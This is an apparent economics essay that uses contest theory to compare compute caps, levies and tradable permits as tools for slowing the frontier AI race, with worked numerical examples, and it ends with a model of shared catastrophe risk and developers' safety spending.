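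The organiser pays for the prizes, decides how to divide them, and chooses the rule that turns observed performance into winners, but cannot use a tax. It aims to maximise total effort minus the cost of the prizes. In the main model, the contestants are identical and each additional unit of effort costs them more than the last.

The best prize structure gives equal prizes to everyone except one contestant, who gets nothing. With two contestants, this is an ordinary contest for one prize. The best rule for choosing the winner has some noise, but not too much. If luck matters too much, contestants can save effort without losing much. If a tiny lead decides everything, they try to outguess each other and randomise their effort.

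A capped all-pay contest avoids both problems. A contestant who performs below the cap loses to one who reaches it, but exceeding the cap brings no further advantage. If both reach it, each has an even chance of winning.

Letina and colleagues illustrate this with two contestants whose cost is the square of their effort and who value a sum of money at its square root. Their formulas give a best prize of 0.25, which is worth 0.5 to a contestant, and an effort of 0.5 from each. Each contestant has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.25, the same as the cost of the effort. In their example with noise, the organiser's measurement of each effort is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. The cap on measured effort is therefore 0.4, so that anyone who makes the full effort of 0.5 is sure to reach it.

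A contestant who cuts its effort to 0.4 saves money but reaches the cap only half the time, so its chance of winning drops to 0.25. That chance is worth 0.125, less than the 0.16 that the effort costs. If the error could be as large as 0.2, the organiser would have to lower the cap to 0.3. The same contestant would then reach it three times in four, and its chance of winning would be worth 0.1875, so cutting effort would be profitable. For errors of this kind, Letina and colleagues prove that the capped contest is best as long as the total spread of the error is no more than cost divided by marginal cost, which is 0.25 in this example. An error of up to 0.1 either way has a spread of 0.2, which is within the limit, but an error of up to 0.2 has a spread of 0.4, which is too large (own calculation from their formulas).

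With perfect observation, a suitable Tullock contest does as well as a cap. For two contestants the best exponent is r = 2, applied to what they spend rather than to their effort. A lower exponent would give them too little reason to work, and a higher one would make them randomise. The best exponent rises to 2.4 for three contestants and about 2.8 for four, and keeps rising as more join (own calculation from their formula). A cap is therefore one of several ways the organiser can reach the right degree of competition.

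In the AI race, customers and investors decide what the lead is worth, and a regulator can't award it by coin toss among developers that reach a cap. The regulator can change what compute costs or forbid some purchases, the two options Fu and colleagues compare. Their model therefore fits frontier compute better than *Optimal contest design*, which suits a government research competition with an official judge and a prize fund.

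The developers also differ from the contestants in Letina and colleagues' main model, who are identical. If A and B both valued the lead at $100bn, a levy would have no gap to narrow, and the conditions in Fu and colleagues' appendix would favour no intervention. Letina and colleagues extend their analysis to contestants with different costs, solving the case of two contestants and covering larger groups when the differences are small enough.

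Increasing marginal costs matter too, because they make erratic effort wasteful. Suppose A and B both value the lead at $100bn in an all-pay contest. Without a cap, each is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $100bn, for an average of $50bn. With a cap of $50bn, each can spend $50bn every time. If compute is proportional to spending, average compute is the same in both cases. But if chips become scarcer with each order, so that compute grows only with the square root of spending, the steady $50bn buys about 6 percent more compute on average than the uncapped spending does (own calculation).

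## What changes when the regulator wants less compute

In Fu and colleagues' model, the designer benefits from every dollar spent on compute, whereas a regulator trying to slow the race wants less spending. Some of the model's results still hold under the regulator's goal, but the ranking of levies above hard caps needs a new argument.

### Results that survive the reversal

Fu and colleagues' theorem against intervention also means that no cap or levy can raise total spending in a noisy contest above its level without one. Doing nothing is therefore the best policy for a designer who wants the most spending, but the worst for a regulator who wants less compute.

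The regulator has to start with a target, such as a total it considers safe, because the theorem doesn't determine how low to go. If less compute were always better, the answer would be a ban, and contest theory would be unnecessary. The regulator then has to ask which instrument reaches the target at the least cost.

The advice drawn from the results on costs reverses in the same way. Gavious and colleagues recommend a cap to a designer who wants high average bids when costs are convex and there are enough bidders. A regulator who wants low bids should be wary of a cap under those conditions, because it could raise the average.

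Contest designers usually want a closer race. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues describe a "discouragement effect", in which the weaker contestant cuts back when it faces a stronger one, and look for rules that reduce it. This effect helps a regulator who wants less compute. In the lottery contest, a 1 percent levy on just the part of A's spending above B's level reduces total compute spending by only about $140m, because the closer race offsets some of the reduction. A 1 percent flat levy, which doesn't change the odds, reduces it by $371m (own calculation).

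### Why the ranking of levies and caps needs a new argument

Part of the advantage that Fu and colleagues find in levies comes from extra spending. Where a cap holds both developers level, their designer gains from a levy that lets A pull slightly ahead and raises total spending. The regulator here wants to prevent that increase.

The choice between a cap and a levy also changes in the all-pay contest. Some hard caps raise total spending, but a levy that starts gradually and applies equally to both developers never does. A regulator who wants less compute therefore has reason to choose the levy, while a contest designer who wants more spending would choose the cap.

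### Comparing the instruments at equal compute

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to compare a cap with a levy that leads each developer to buy as much compute as it would under the cap. The two policies then differ only in who gets the money, so the comparison holds whether the regulator wants more compute or less.

Under a hard cap of $18.52bn in the lottery contest, A spends the full $18.52bn and B spends $14.81bn. A would still like to spend more, because its next dollar of compute is worth

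100 × 14.81 / (18.52 + 14.81)² = $1.33.

The regulator could replace the cap with a free allowance of $14.81bn and a levy of one third on anything above it. Each dollar of compute above the allowance would then cost A $1.33, so A would stop at $18.52bn without a cap. At $14.81bn, another dollar of compute is worth exactly $1 to B, so B would stop there and pay no levy. Compute spending would be the same as under the cap, and the government would collect $1.23bn, a third of the $3.70bn that A spends above the allowance.

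A $10bn cap binds both developers, and at that level the next dollar of spending is worth $2.50 to A and $1.50 to B. A levy of 50 percent on the first $10bn and at least 150 percent on spending above that also keeps both at $10bn, and it raises $5bn from each.

The same method works for other caps (own derivation). If a cap limits only A, the regulator exempts spending up to B's level and charges A, on each dollar above that, the amount by which its next dollar of compute is worth more than a dollar. If a cap limits both developers, the value of the next dollar to B determines the levy rate on spending below the cap, and its value to A determines the rate above it. With three or more developers, the lower rate depends on the developer at the cap that values the next dollar least, and the upper rate on the one that values it most. A regulator who values revenue at all, and doesn't mind where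 it comes from, should prefer the levy to the cap.

The one exception in the running example is a cap of exactly $15bn. B is then only just willing to spend the full amount, so any charge on spending below $15bn would make it cut back, and a levy that reproduces the cap exactly collects nothing. For caps that stop only A, the equivalent levy raises at most about $1.25bn. Revenue grows quickly once the cap falls below $15bn, reaching $20bn at a cap of $5bn (own calculation).

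The argument has three conditions:

- The regulator has to know the prizes. If A valued the lead at $120bn instead of $100bn, the one-third levy would let it spend $21.6bn, while the cap would still hold it at $18.52bn.
- The exponent r should be no more than 1. Each developer's profit then has a single peak, so it is enough to check the value of the next dollar. At higher values, a developer may prefer to drop out. At r = 3, the rate that matched B's next dollar at $10bn would raise B's outlay to $45bn for an even chance of $60bn, and B would leave the race.
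- The government has to be able to collect the levy. Reproducing a $5bn cap takes a rate of 200 percent up to the cap and 400 percent beyond it. At such rates, developers have strong reasons to hide all their compute, while under a cap they only have reason to hide the excess.

### When only the total matters

A regulator who cares about total compute but not how the developers share it can collect more with a flat levy. In the lottery contest, a 12.5 percent levy lowers the total to $33.3bn, the same total as under the $18.52bn cap, and raises $4.2bn. An 87.5 percent levy lowers it to $20bn, the same total as under the $10bn cap, and raises $17.5bn.

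The flat levy scales down spending at every level of noise, so it works even when r isn't small. In the all-pay contest, a 140 percent levy cuts average total spending from $48bn to $20bn and raises $28bn (own calculation).

A graduated levy sometimes collects slightly more than a flat one. Revenue is outlay minus compute spending, so with the compute total fixed, maximising revenue means maximising outlay. A designer who values revenue as much as spending (λ = 1) solves the same problem. Under the conditions in Fu and colleagues' appendix, that designer keeps the lottery contest unchanged when B's prize is more than half of A's. With prizes of $100bn and $60bn, the regulator therefore can't raise more than the flat levy does by charging higher spending at a higher rate.

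If B valued the lead at only $40bn, a two-rate levy would collect more than a flat one. To bring total compute spending to $20bn, the regulator would charge 36 percent on spending up to B's level and 61 percent on spending above it, and would collect $8.9bn. A flat levy that led to the same total spending would collect $8.6bn (own calculation).

### Who keeps the money

The table shows two ceilings on total spending, each reached in three ways.

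| Policy | A's compute spending | B's compute spending | Levy revenue | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $23.4bn | $14.1bn | 0 | $39.1bn | $8.4bn |
| **Total of $33.3bn** | | | | | |
| Hard cap of $18.52bn | $18.5bn | $14.8bn | 0 | $37.0bn | $11.9bn |
| One-third levy above $14.81bn | $18.5bn | $14.8bn | $1.2bn | $35.8bn | $11.9bn |
| 12.5% flat levy | $20.8bn | $12.5bn | $4.2bn | $39.1bn | $8.4bn |
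| **Total of $20bn** | | | | | |
| Hard cap of $10bn | $10.0bn | $10.0bn | 0 | $40.0bn | $20.0bn |
| 50% levy to $10bn, 150% beyond | $10.0bn | $10.0bn | $10.0bn | $35.0bn | $15.0bn |
| 87.5% flat levy | $12.5bn | $7.5bn | $17.5bn | $39.1bn | $8.4bn |

(Own calculations for the lottery contest.)

Companies that sell chips and electricity lose $17.5bn of sales under all three policies in the lower block. Under the flat levy, the whole sum goes to the state and the developers' profits don't change. Under the cap, the developers gain a combined $12.5bn. Nobody receives the remaining $5bn, because B, which values the lead less, wins more often.

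Both developers therefore prefer the $10bn cap to either levy. They even prefer it to no policy, because each saves money it would otherwise spend keeping up with the other. Neither could keep to such a limit under an informal agreement, but a legal cap lets each trust that the other will comply.

A and B disagree about milder limits. The $18.52bn cap lowers A's expected profit by $2bn because it reduces A's chance of winning, whereas the 12.5 percent flat levy leaves A's expected profit unchanged. B still prefers the cap, and A agrees only when the cap falls below about $10.9bn (own calculation). A leading developer that lobbies for a flat levy may therefore be protecting its lead, and a challenger that lobbies for a cap may be trying to catch up.

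Developers' support for a cap is also poor evidence that it will reduce compute. In the example by Olszewski and Siegel with steeply rising costs, a hard cap raises the average bid, yet no contestant is worse off and most are better off. A contestant who values a prize at 0.6 expects to gain 0.2 with the cap and 0.1 without it. A charge on high bids changes nobody's payoff, so these contestants would vote for the cap, although only the charge lowers bids.

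### What the revenue is worth

The only advantage of a levy that reproduces a cap exactly is the revenue it raises. If the government wastes that money, the public gains nothing from the levy. A regulator who also counts developers' profits should then prefer the cap, because the levy takes money from developers and nobody benefits. This regulator should choose the levy only if a dollar is worth more to the public in the treasury than in the developers' accounts. That may well be true if the revenue pays for oversight or replaces a more damaging tax.

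Governments may also return the levy revenue to developers, and the effect depends on how they do it. Suppose the government collects $10bn through the levy that reproduces the $10bn cap, and gives each developer $5bn regardless of how much it spent on compute. The refund gives neither developer a reason to change its compute spending, and their profits go back to $40bn and $20bn, as under the cap.

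If each developer gets back what it paid, the levy has no effect. The same happens if the revenue from a flat levy goes to the winner, for example through government contracts for the leading developer. In the lottery contest, a developer that pays 60 percent of the levy revenue also has a 60 percent chance of receiving all the revenue. Its expected refund equals its payment, so compute spending returns to $37.5bn (own derivation).

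### Taxing or capping political contributions

Cotton (2009), in *Should we tax or cap political contributions?*, compared taxes and caps in a setting where payments also carry information. A politician can sell policy favours to interest groups, or he can sell access, which gives a group the chance to show him evidence for the policy it wants. Selling access leads to better policy but brings in less money than selling favours.

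A binding limit on contributions makes the politician more likely to sell access, which can benefit his constituents. But it also distorts what he can infer from contributions about the groups' evidence, which tends to make policy worse. A tax can ensure that he sells access without this distortion. Cotton concludes that a representative constituent would strictly prefer the tax to either a limit or no reform, although the politician may prefer the limit.

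An earlier paper, *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access* (Cotton 2007), explains how contributions come to carry information. In its model, the groups that pay most get to present their evidence, which would expose any group that had paid to look stronger than it was. Groups with better evidence therefore pay more, and the politician can use payments to judge even the groups he never meets. Under a contribution limit, many groups pay the maximum, and he can no longer tell them apart.

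The formulas in the earlier paper suggest why a tax avoids this problem. Suppose getting its own policy instead of the rival's is worth $3m to each of two groups, and their evidence is equally likely to have any strength from zero to one. The politician earns $3m by selling the favour and an average of $1m by selling access. If good policy is worth $1.5m to him, he sells the favour for the extra $2m. A tax of just over a quarter of every payment reduces that extra money to less than $1.5m, so he sells access instead. The groups still pay according to the strength of their evidence (own calculation).

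The preference for a tax depends on the politician having a choice between favours and access, and on payments revealing something he needs to know. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues say that the result holds "under certain circumstances". Hidden differences in wealth complicate it, because a small payment may come from a poor group with good evidence. A limit can then be better than no rules, but in Cotton's worked example this is true only if more than about 75 percent of groups are poor and their budgets fall within a very narrow range.

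Cotton's reason for preferring a tax has little to do with the total amount of money, so it doesn't directly support a levy meant to reduce compute. Customers can also test AI models themselves rather than having to judge them by what developers spent.

The point about information still applies to the regulator, however. If A spends the full amount allowed under an $18.52bn cap, a regulator who knows that the race is a lottery can infer only that A values the lead at $75bn or more. Under a 12.5 percent flat levy, the regulator could work out from the developers' spending that A values the lead at $100bn (own calculation), and could use that figure to set next year's rate.

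### Choosing an instrument for each aim

If the regulator wants a particular total of compute, the flat levy is the best choice in this model. It achieves that total at any level of noise, raises the most money or close to it, and leaves the developers' chances of winning unchanged. This assumes that the regulator knows roughly what the developers would spend without the levy.

If the regulator worries mainly about the most powerful single system, it may want a ceiling on how much compute any one developer has. A hard cap or a levy above a free allowance suits this aim better than a flat levy, because it applies only to A. A flat levy would need a rate of 26.6 percent to bring A's spending down to $18.52bn, and would also cut B's to $11.1bn, even though B was never near the ceiling.

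The hard cap is safer than the levy when the race has little noise. In the all-pay contest, the 140 percent flat levy lowers A's average spending to $12.5bn, but A still sometimes spends as much as $25bn (own calculation). Lowering the average is not enough if a single large training run could do serious damage.

A flat levy can't make frontier compute less concentrated, because it doesn't narrow the gap between the developers. The $18.52bn cap reduces A's share of compute spending from 62.5 to 55.6 percent, and any cap of $15bn or less reduces it to half. The graduated levy that reproduces the cap has the same effect on shares, but it raises $2.9bn less than a flat levy that leads to the same total compute spending. Reducing concentration can conflict with reducing total compute, because B responds to the $18.52bn cap by spending $0.8bn more. In a race with little noise, B's increase can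 exceed A's reduction, so that total spending rises.

A regulator with more than one aim can combine the instruments. A 50 percent levy on all compute spending and a hard cap of $10bn have the same effect as the levy with a 150 percent upper band. They raise the same $10bn, but the regulator no longer has to work out how high a rate would stop A. In *A Theory of Small Campaign Contributions*, Bouton, Castanheira and Drazen (2020) also argue for combining caps with a progressive tax, although the donors in their model try to influence an election rather than compete for a prize of their own.

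## Uncertain prizes and new entrants

If a regulator knows the prizes, the noise and the number of developers, it can reach the same total compute spending with a cap or a levy. If it guesses wrong, both miss the target, but a hard cap still limits each developer's spending however valuable the lead turns out to be, while spending under a levy grows with the prize. However, a hard cap can attract new developers because it makes racing cheaper.

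### Weitzman's rule

In environmental economics, the standard answer to this kind of uncertainty comes from Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). An authority can order producers to make a certain quantity, or it can set a price and let them decide how much to make. With full information the choice makes no difference, because every quantity has a matching price. It matters only when the authority has to act before it learns what production costs and can't revise the decision for a while.

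Weitzman writes his model for desirable goods, so it treats pollution as a shortage of clean air. For compute, the good is restraint, meaning compute that developers don't buy. Its cost is whatever people lose by going without that compute, and its benefit is the harm avoided. His formula is

advantage of a price over a quantity ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which measures how unsure the authority is about the cost of the next unit of restraint. C″ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises. B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each further unit of restraint avoids less harm than the last. The first term is therefore a loss from letting the quantity vary, and the second is a gain from letting producers adjust to their true costs. The price is better if C″ is larger than the size of B″, and the quantity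 is better if C″ is smaller.

Suppose C″ is 2 and the marginal cost is equally likely to turn out $4 higher or $4 lower than expected, so σ² is 16. The producer adjusts by 4/2, or two units, under a price and not at all under a fixed quantity. If B″ is −1, the ideal adjustment is 4/3 of a unit, which is closer to two than to zero, and the formula gives the price a $2 advantage. If B″ is −3, the ideal adjustment is 0.8 of a unit, which is closer to zero, and the fixed quantity has a $2 advantage (own example).

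Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't appear in the formula, because it hurts both instruments equally. But when costs and benefits move together, that favours the quantity. This could matter a lot for AI. If the lead is worth more because the systems are more powerful, they may also be more dangerous, and developers would then resist restraint most when it does the most good. In the example with B″ at −1, the price loses its advantage once each extra dollar of marginal cost comes with more than 25 cents of extra marginal benefit (own calculation).

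Weitzman also finds that prices do better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a price leads low-cost producers to produce more. With three such producers and the same industry-wide cost curve, the price would have a $2 advantage even with B″ at −3 (own calculation from his formula). This benefit is probably smaller for frontier developers, since all their prizes depend on what advanced AI is worth.

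### Why a race is different

Weitzman's producer has no rivals, so its cost curve determines both how far it responds to a price and what that response costs society. In a contest, the two have to be worked out separately.

In another invented example, three equally strong developers compete in a lottery contest for a lead that each values at $90bn. Each wins with probability 1/3, so under the spending rule each spends 90 × 1/3 × 2/3, or $20bn. Total compute spending is $60bn, and each developer expects a profit of $10bn. If only one developer cut its spending to $10bn, its expected profit would fall to $8bn. If all three did, each would expect a profit of $20bn. A developer's reluctance to cut back alone is therefore weak evidence of how much society would lose if everyone cut back (own calculation).

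*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) later added strategic behaviour between governments that regulate pollution affecting one another. Each government should still choose its instrument by the sign of the original formula, provided their uncertainties are independent. This result may help two countries that regulate AI separately, but it doesn't cover rivalry between the companies they regulate.

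### A wrong guess about the prize or the noise

A $10bn cap on each developer and a 100 percent levy both cut total compute spending from $60bn to $30bn. If the regulator has underestimated the prize and it is really $180bn, the developers would spend $120bn without a policy. They still spend $30bn under the cap, but they spend $60bn under the levy, which is the same total the regulator set out to halve. Holding them to $30bn would have taken a levy of 300 percent. If the prize is instead $45bn, the levy reduces the total to $15bn, while the cap has no effect because each developer wants to spend only $10bn.

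A wrong guess about r has a similar effect, because spending is proportional to r times the prize as long as no developer randomises. At r = 0.5, total spending is $15bn under the levy and $30bn under the cap. At r = 1.5, the highest value at which none of the three developers randomises, it is $45bn under the levy and $30bn under the cap. The all-pay contest gives the same two totals on average. Misjudging the noise can't do much more damage than this, because equal developers never expect to spend more in total than the prize, whereas the prize itself has no such limit (own calculation).

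How steeply catastrophe risk rises with compute matters for the choice between a cap and a levy, because it determines whether total spending that varies is worse than steady spending. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be $45bn or $135bn. Total spending is then $30bn under the cap whichever prize occurs, but either $15bn or $45bn under the levy, which also averages $30bn. If harm is proportional to compute, expected harm is the same under both policies. If harm grows with the square of compute, expected harm is 25 percent higher under the levy (own calculation).

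This agrees with Weitzman's rule when harm is steep, but gives a different reason for choosing a price when harm is flat. In his model, a price is useful because producers respond to their true costs. In the race, the developers and the treasury together keep $60bn on average under either policy, because extra compute doesn't make the prize larger. The levy's only advantage is that $30bn of this goes to the treasury. The case for letting compute grow is stronger if the prize is high because customers want better models, since customers would then benefit too.

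Weitzman also warns that prices can fail badly when marginal costs are nearly flat, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large change in quantity. The logit contest has this problem, as in the example where a 25 percent levy stopped A from spending. In the Tullock contest, a 100 percent levy always halves compute spending, so the regulator is unsure only of the spending level before the levy.

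### When new developers can join

So far the cap looks safer against mistakes, but the number of developers may also change. Suppose anyone can join the race by paying a fixed cost of $7.5bn for staff and buildings, and newcomers are as capable as existing developers.

Without a policy, each of three developers earns $10bn before this cost, which is enough to cover it. If a fourth joined, each would earn only $5.6bn, which is not enough, so the number stays at three. A flat levy doesn't change profits, so three developers remain and the total stays at $30bn. But under the $10bn cap, racing is more profitable. With five developers, each expects to win $18bn and spends $10bn, leaving $8bn to cover the fixed cost. A sixth would reduce that to $5bn, so five developers compete and spend $50bn in total instead of $30bn (own calculation).

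A mild cap could achieve almost nothing, because with a cap of just under $15bn per developer, a fourth developer joins and total spending is again close to $60bn. To bring total spending back to $30bn, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about $4.3bn, with seven developers competing.

Entry also removes the cap's protection against a wrong guess about the prize, because a cap on each developer limits total spending only if the number of developers is fixed. If the prize is $180bn, ten developers enter under the $10bn cap and spend $100bn in total. Under the levy, there are four, who spend $67.5bn in total (own calculation).

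Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, found a similar problem with pollution limits. In his model, many small, identical firms can enter or leave an industry. If the regulator gives each firm the limit that would be best with the right number of firms, too many enter because each newcomer gets a valuable right to pollute for free, and total pollution is too high. To meet an industry-wide target, the regulator has to set each firm's limit even lower. Spulber expects firms to complain that they must cut back while newcomers keep arriving, and to ask for restrictions on entry. A pollution tax avoids the problem because firms pay for every unit they emit. Tradable permits also avoid it.

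Spulber's theorem doesn't apply directly to frontier developers, because they are few and large. The mechanism is also partly different, since a cap in the AI race attracts entrants by limiting how much rivals can spend against each other. Spulber also notes that when entrants are large, a newcomer can pay more in tax than the harm it adds, which discourages entry too much.

The example depends on newcomers being nearly as strong as the existing developers. To cover its costs under the $10bn cap, a fourth developer would have to value the lead at $70bn or more, and a fifth at $87.5bn or more. The size of the fixed cost matters less, because any fixed cost that would, with no policy, leave exactly three developers lets in at least a fourth under the cap (own calculation). But building a frontier developer takes time, so a cap might hold the total down until entrants arrive.

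If the entry cost consists of compute, the levy also applies to it. Joining then costs $15bn and only two developers remain, so a levy on compute could leave the frontier more concentrated. The cap has the opposite effect and results in five developers with $10bn of compute each, instead of three with $20bn each. A regulator who worries only about the largest single system may not mind the additional developers.

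### Splitting one company into several

Even without new entrants, a developer can get round a cap by splitting into several companies. Suppose one of the three sets up a second company that shares its staff and buildings, so there is no second entry cost. Each of the four companies now spends $10bn, and the owner's two account for half of all compute spending. The owner's expected profit rises from $20bn to $25bn. If the other two developers do the same, six companies spend $60bn in total, each owner's expected profit falls to $10bn, and the cap no longer reduces spending (own calculation).

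The split works this well because in a lottery contest two companies spending $10bn each have the same combined chance of winning as one spending $20bn. When r is above 1, the two companies' combined chance is lower than the single company's.

A graduated levy gives developers a reason to split into separate companies, because each new company gets its own free allowance. Splitting doesn't reduce the bill under a flat levy, since two companies spending $20bn between them pay the same total as one.

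Lawmakers could add up the compute of all companies under common ownership and apply one cap, or one allowance, to the total. They would then have to define ownership. If the test were a majority of the shares, a developer could keep 49 percent of a company and take most of its research through a licence. A test based on control would also have to cover contracts, such as an exclusive right to another company's models. An investor with a 30 percent stake in each of two rival developers is a harder case, because the two may still compete. None of these rules would stop truly independent entrants, so the regulator also needs a levy or a limit on the industry as a whole.

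### An industry-wide quota

Under tradable permits, the government fixes total compute and lets developers buy and sell the right to use it. Weitzman credits this approach to the economist J. H. Dales in a footnote and considers it better in theory than separate quotas when many firms produce the same thing. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such allowances for running finished models but not for training them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys compute permits as a way to share out income from AI.

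Suppose the government auctions permits for $30bn of compute spending, and no developer is large enough to influence the price. With three developers and a $90bn prize, a permit for one dollar of compute sells for $1, and the result is the same as under the 100 percent levy. If the prize is $180bn, the permit price rises to $3 and total compute spending remains $30bn. A fourth developer would have to buy permits from the same pool, so the total would still be $30bn (own calculation).

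How the government hands out the permits still affects entry. If it gave every developer, including newcomers, an equal share for free, up to eight could cover the fixed costs of entry. Together they would spend $60bn on entry but still use only $30bn of compute (own calculation).

A quota can be set at the wrong level. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) addresses this by combining tradable licences with charges. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) describes hybrids in which a tax sets a ceiling on the permit price and a subsidy may set a floor. Firms can exceed the quota by paying the tax when the price reaches the ceiling, and the government pays them to leave permits unused when it falls to the floor. Oxera concludes that hybrids are more efficient than taxes or permits alone when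 costs are uncertain.

The ceiling protects against a quota that is too tight, and the floor against one that is too loose. With a ceiling of $2 and a floor of $0.50, the three developers spend $40bn if the prize is $180bn and $20bn if it is $45bn. The floor is useful to a regulator who wants less compute, but the ceiling is harder to justify than it is for pollution. A high permit price in a pollution market is a sign that cutting pollution has become expensive, while in a race it may mean only that the developers badly want to beat each other.

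### A levy with a limit on top

A regulator can also charge an ordinary levy up to some threshold and a prohibitive one above it. Suppose each of the three developers pays a 100 percent levy on its first $12bn of compute and cannot afford the levy on anything more. If the prize is $90bn, as expected, each buys $10bn and the threshold has no effect. If the prize is $180bn, each stops at $12bn instead of buying $20bn. The threshold limits spending if the prize is larger than expected, and the levy below it makes racing less profitable than it would be under a plain cap.

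Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, point out that many regulators already charge polluters in steps like these. For a single polluter, a charge that rises in line with the harm from each extra unit gives the right amount of pollution even if the regulator knows nothing about the firm's costs. With several firms, the larger ones face a higher charge on their last unit, so the industry doesn't make its cuts where they are cheapest. Permit trading gives every firm the same price, which is why Kennedy and colleagues see Roberts and Spence's design as a stepped charge whose unused portions firms can trade. But they expect trading to be harder for regulators to administer.

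| Policy | Prize $45bn, three developers | Prize $90bn, three developers | Prize $180bn, three developers | Prize $90bn, open entry | Prize $180bn, open entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30bn | $60bn | $120bn | $60bn (3) | $135bn (4) |
| Hard cap of $10bn each | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn | $50bn (5) | $100bn (10) |
| 100% levy | $15bn | $30bn | $60bn | $30bn (3) | $67.5bn (4) |
| 100% levy, prohibitive above $12bn each | $15bn | $30bn | $36bn | $30bn (3) | $60bn (5) |
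| Permits for $30bn | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn (3) | $30bn (4) |
| Permits for $30bn, price between $0.50 and $2 | $20bn | $30bn | $40bn | $30bn (3) | $45bn (4) |

(Own calculations of total compute spending at r = 1. The number of developers under open entry is in brackets.)

### When one developer can buy most of the permits

Permits look best in the table, but the calculations assume that developers take the permit price as given, which is doubtful when there are only a few of them. Hahn (1982), in *Market power and transferable property rights*, modelled how a single powerful firm can manipulate a permit market to its own advantage. According to *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*, trading then no longer minimizes total costs, and the final distribution of pollution depends partly on who first received the permits.

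A race gives developers another reason to buy permits, because a rival can't use the permits they hold. Suppose A and B again have prizes of $100bn and $60bn, and the government issues permits for $20bn in a lottery contest. If both take the permit price as given, A buys $12.5bn and B buys $7.5bn, just as under an 87.5 percent flat levy. But if both use all their permits, moving $1bn of permits from B to A raises A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth $5bn to A and costs B only $3bn. Once A takes this into account, it is willing to outbid B for every permit (own derivation).

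A wouldn't need to use all the permits it bought. If B had only $1bn of permits left, A would use about $9bn of its $19bn and leave the rest idle. If B sold out completely, A could win with a trivial amount of compute. B expects a profit of $15bn from using its $7.5bn of permits, so it would sell them for anything above $15bn, and A would gain up to $50bn from the deal (own calculation). Total compute would fall far below the quota, but only one developer would be left in the race. The sale would amount to a merger, and competition authorities might treat it as one.

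A limit on how many permits each owner may hold would prevent this. If neither developer could hold more than half, each would have $10bn of compute, as under a hard cap of that amount. The total would stay fixed even if newcomers arrived, though the government would again need rules on common ownership to stop A from buying permits through a second company.

Trading is also the wrong approach if harm depends on each developer's compute, not just the total. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, and tradable quotas are never the most efficient when the benefits of restricting each good are independent. If the danger comes from the most powerful single system, moving a permit from B to A adds to the risk without changing the total.

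## Shared catastrophe risk and safety spending

In the contest papers, a developer that spends more on compute hurts only its rivals. The papers leave out that one developer's speed can cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, and that compute can make models safer as well as more capable.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) began this line of research with *Racing to the Precipice*, which models a one-round race in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on real companies, which may lose customers to a less cautious rival if they delay a model for further testing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the compute and time that safety takes an "alignment tax", a common term that does not refer to a levy.

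Catastrophe risk changes the comparison between caps and levies only when it depends on what developers do. If there were instead a fixed 20 percent chance that no developer survived to benefit from the lead, each would value the lead 20 percent less and spend 20 percent less (own derivation).

### Eighteen months or 69

Gan models three developers during a takeoff period that starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a constant share of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much.

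The chance of winning follows the logit form, with arrival dates in place of spending. Gan's contest sensitivity is 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of both of its two rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning.

Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. In the main calibration, the first effect is larger. When the three developers race, they put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one capability research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the share falls to 0.06 percent, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe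 drops to 6 percent.

The three developers race because none of them gains by waiting alone. If one arrives a month later, survival becomes about 2.75 percent more likely in relative terms. But the wait lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and its worse odds of winning the prize lower it by another 2.5 percent. The gain and the losses cancel, so it stays at 50 percent. If all three waited a month, survival would become about 8.3 percent more likely, their odds of winning would not change, and each would lose only the 0.25 percent.

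More generally, write V for the reduction in cumulative hazard when everyone takes a month longer, N for the number of developers, δ for the monthly discount rate, κ for the contest sensitivity and π for the prize's share of everything at stake. Racing developers settle where

V = Nδ + κ(N − 1)π,

while the common rule settles where V = δ. Two forces separate these conditions. Each developer ignores the benefit of its own delay to the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and each also competes for the prize.

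The share of the gap due to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. If a lottery awards the prize regardless of speed, research drops to 0.33 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent. This closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If each developer instead counts all the hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize, research drops to 3.1 percent and the probability to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes the last 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Because the two forces multiply each other, removing either one first closes most of the gap.

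| | 75% catastrophe probability when racing | 25% catastrophe probability when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes before the hazard externality | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the contest goes after it | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

(Figures from Gan.)

At the lower level of danger, the hazard externality therefore explains more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. Contest theory explains the race better if racing is very dangerous.

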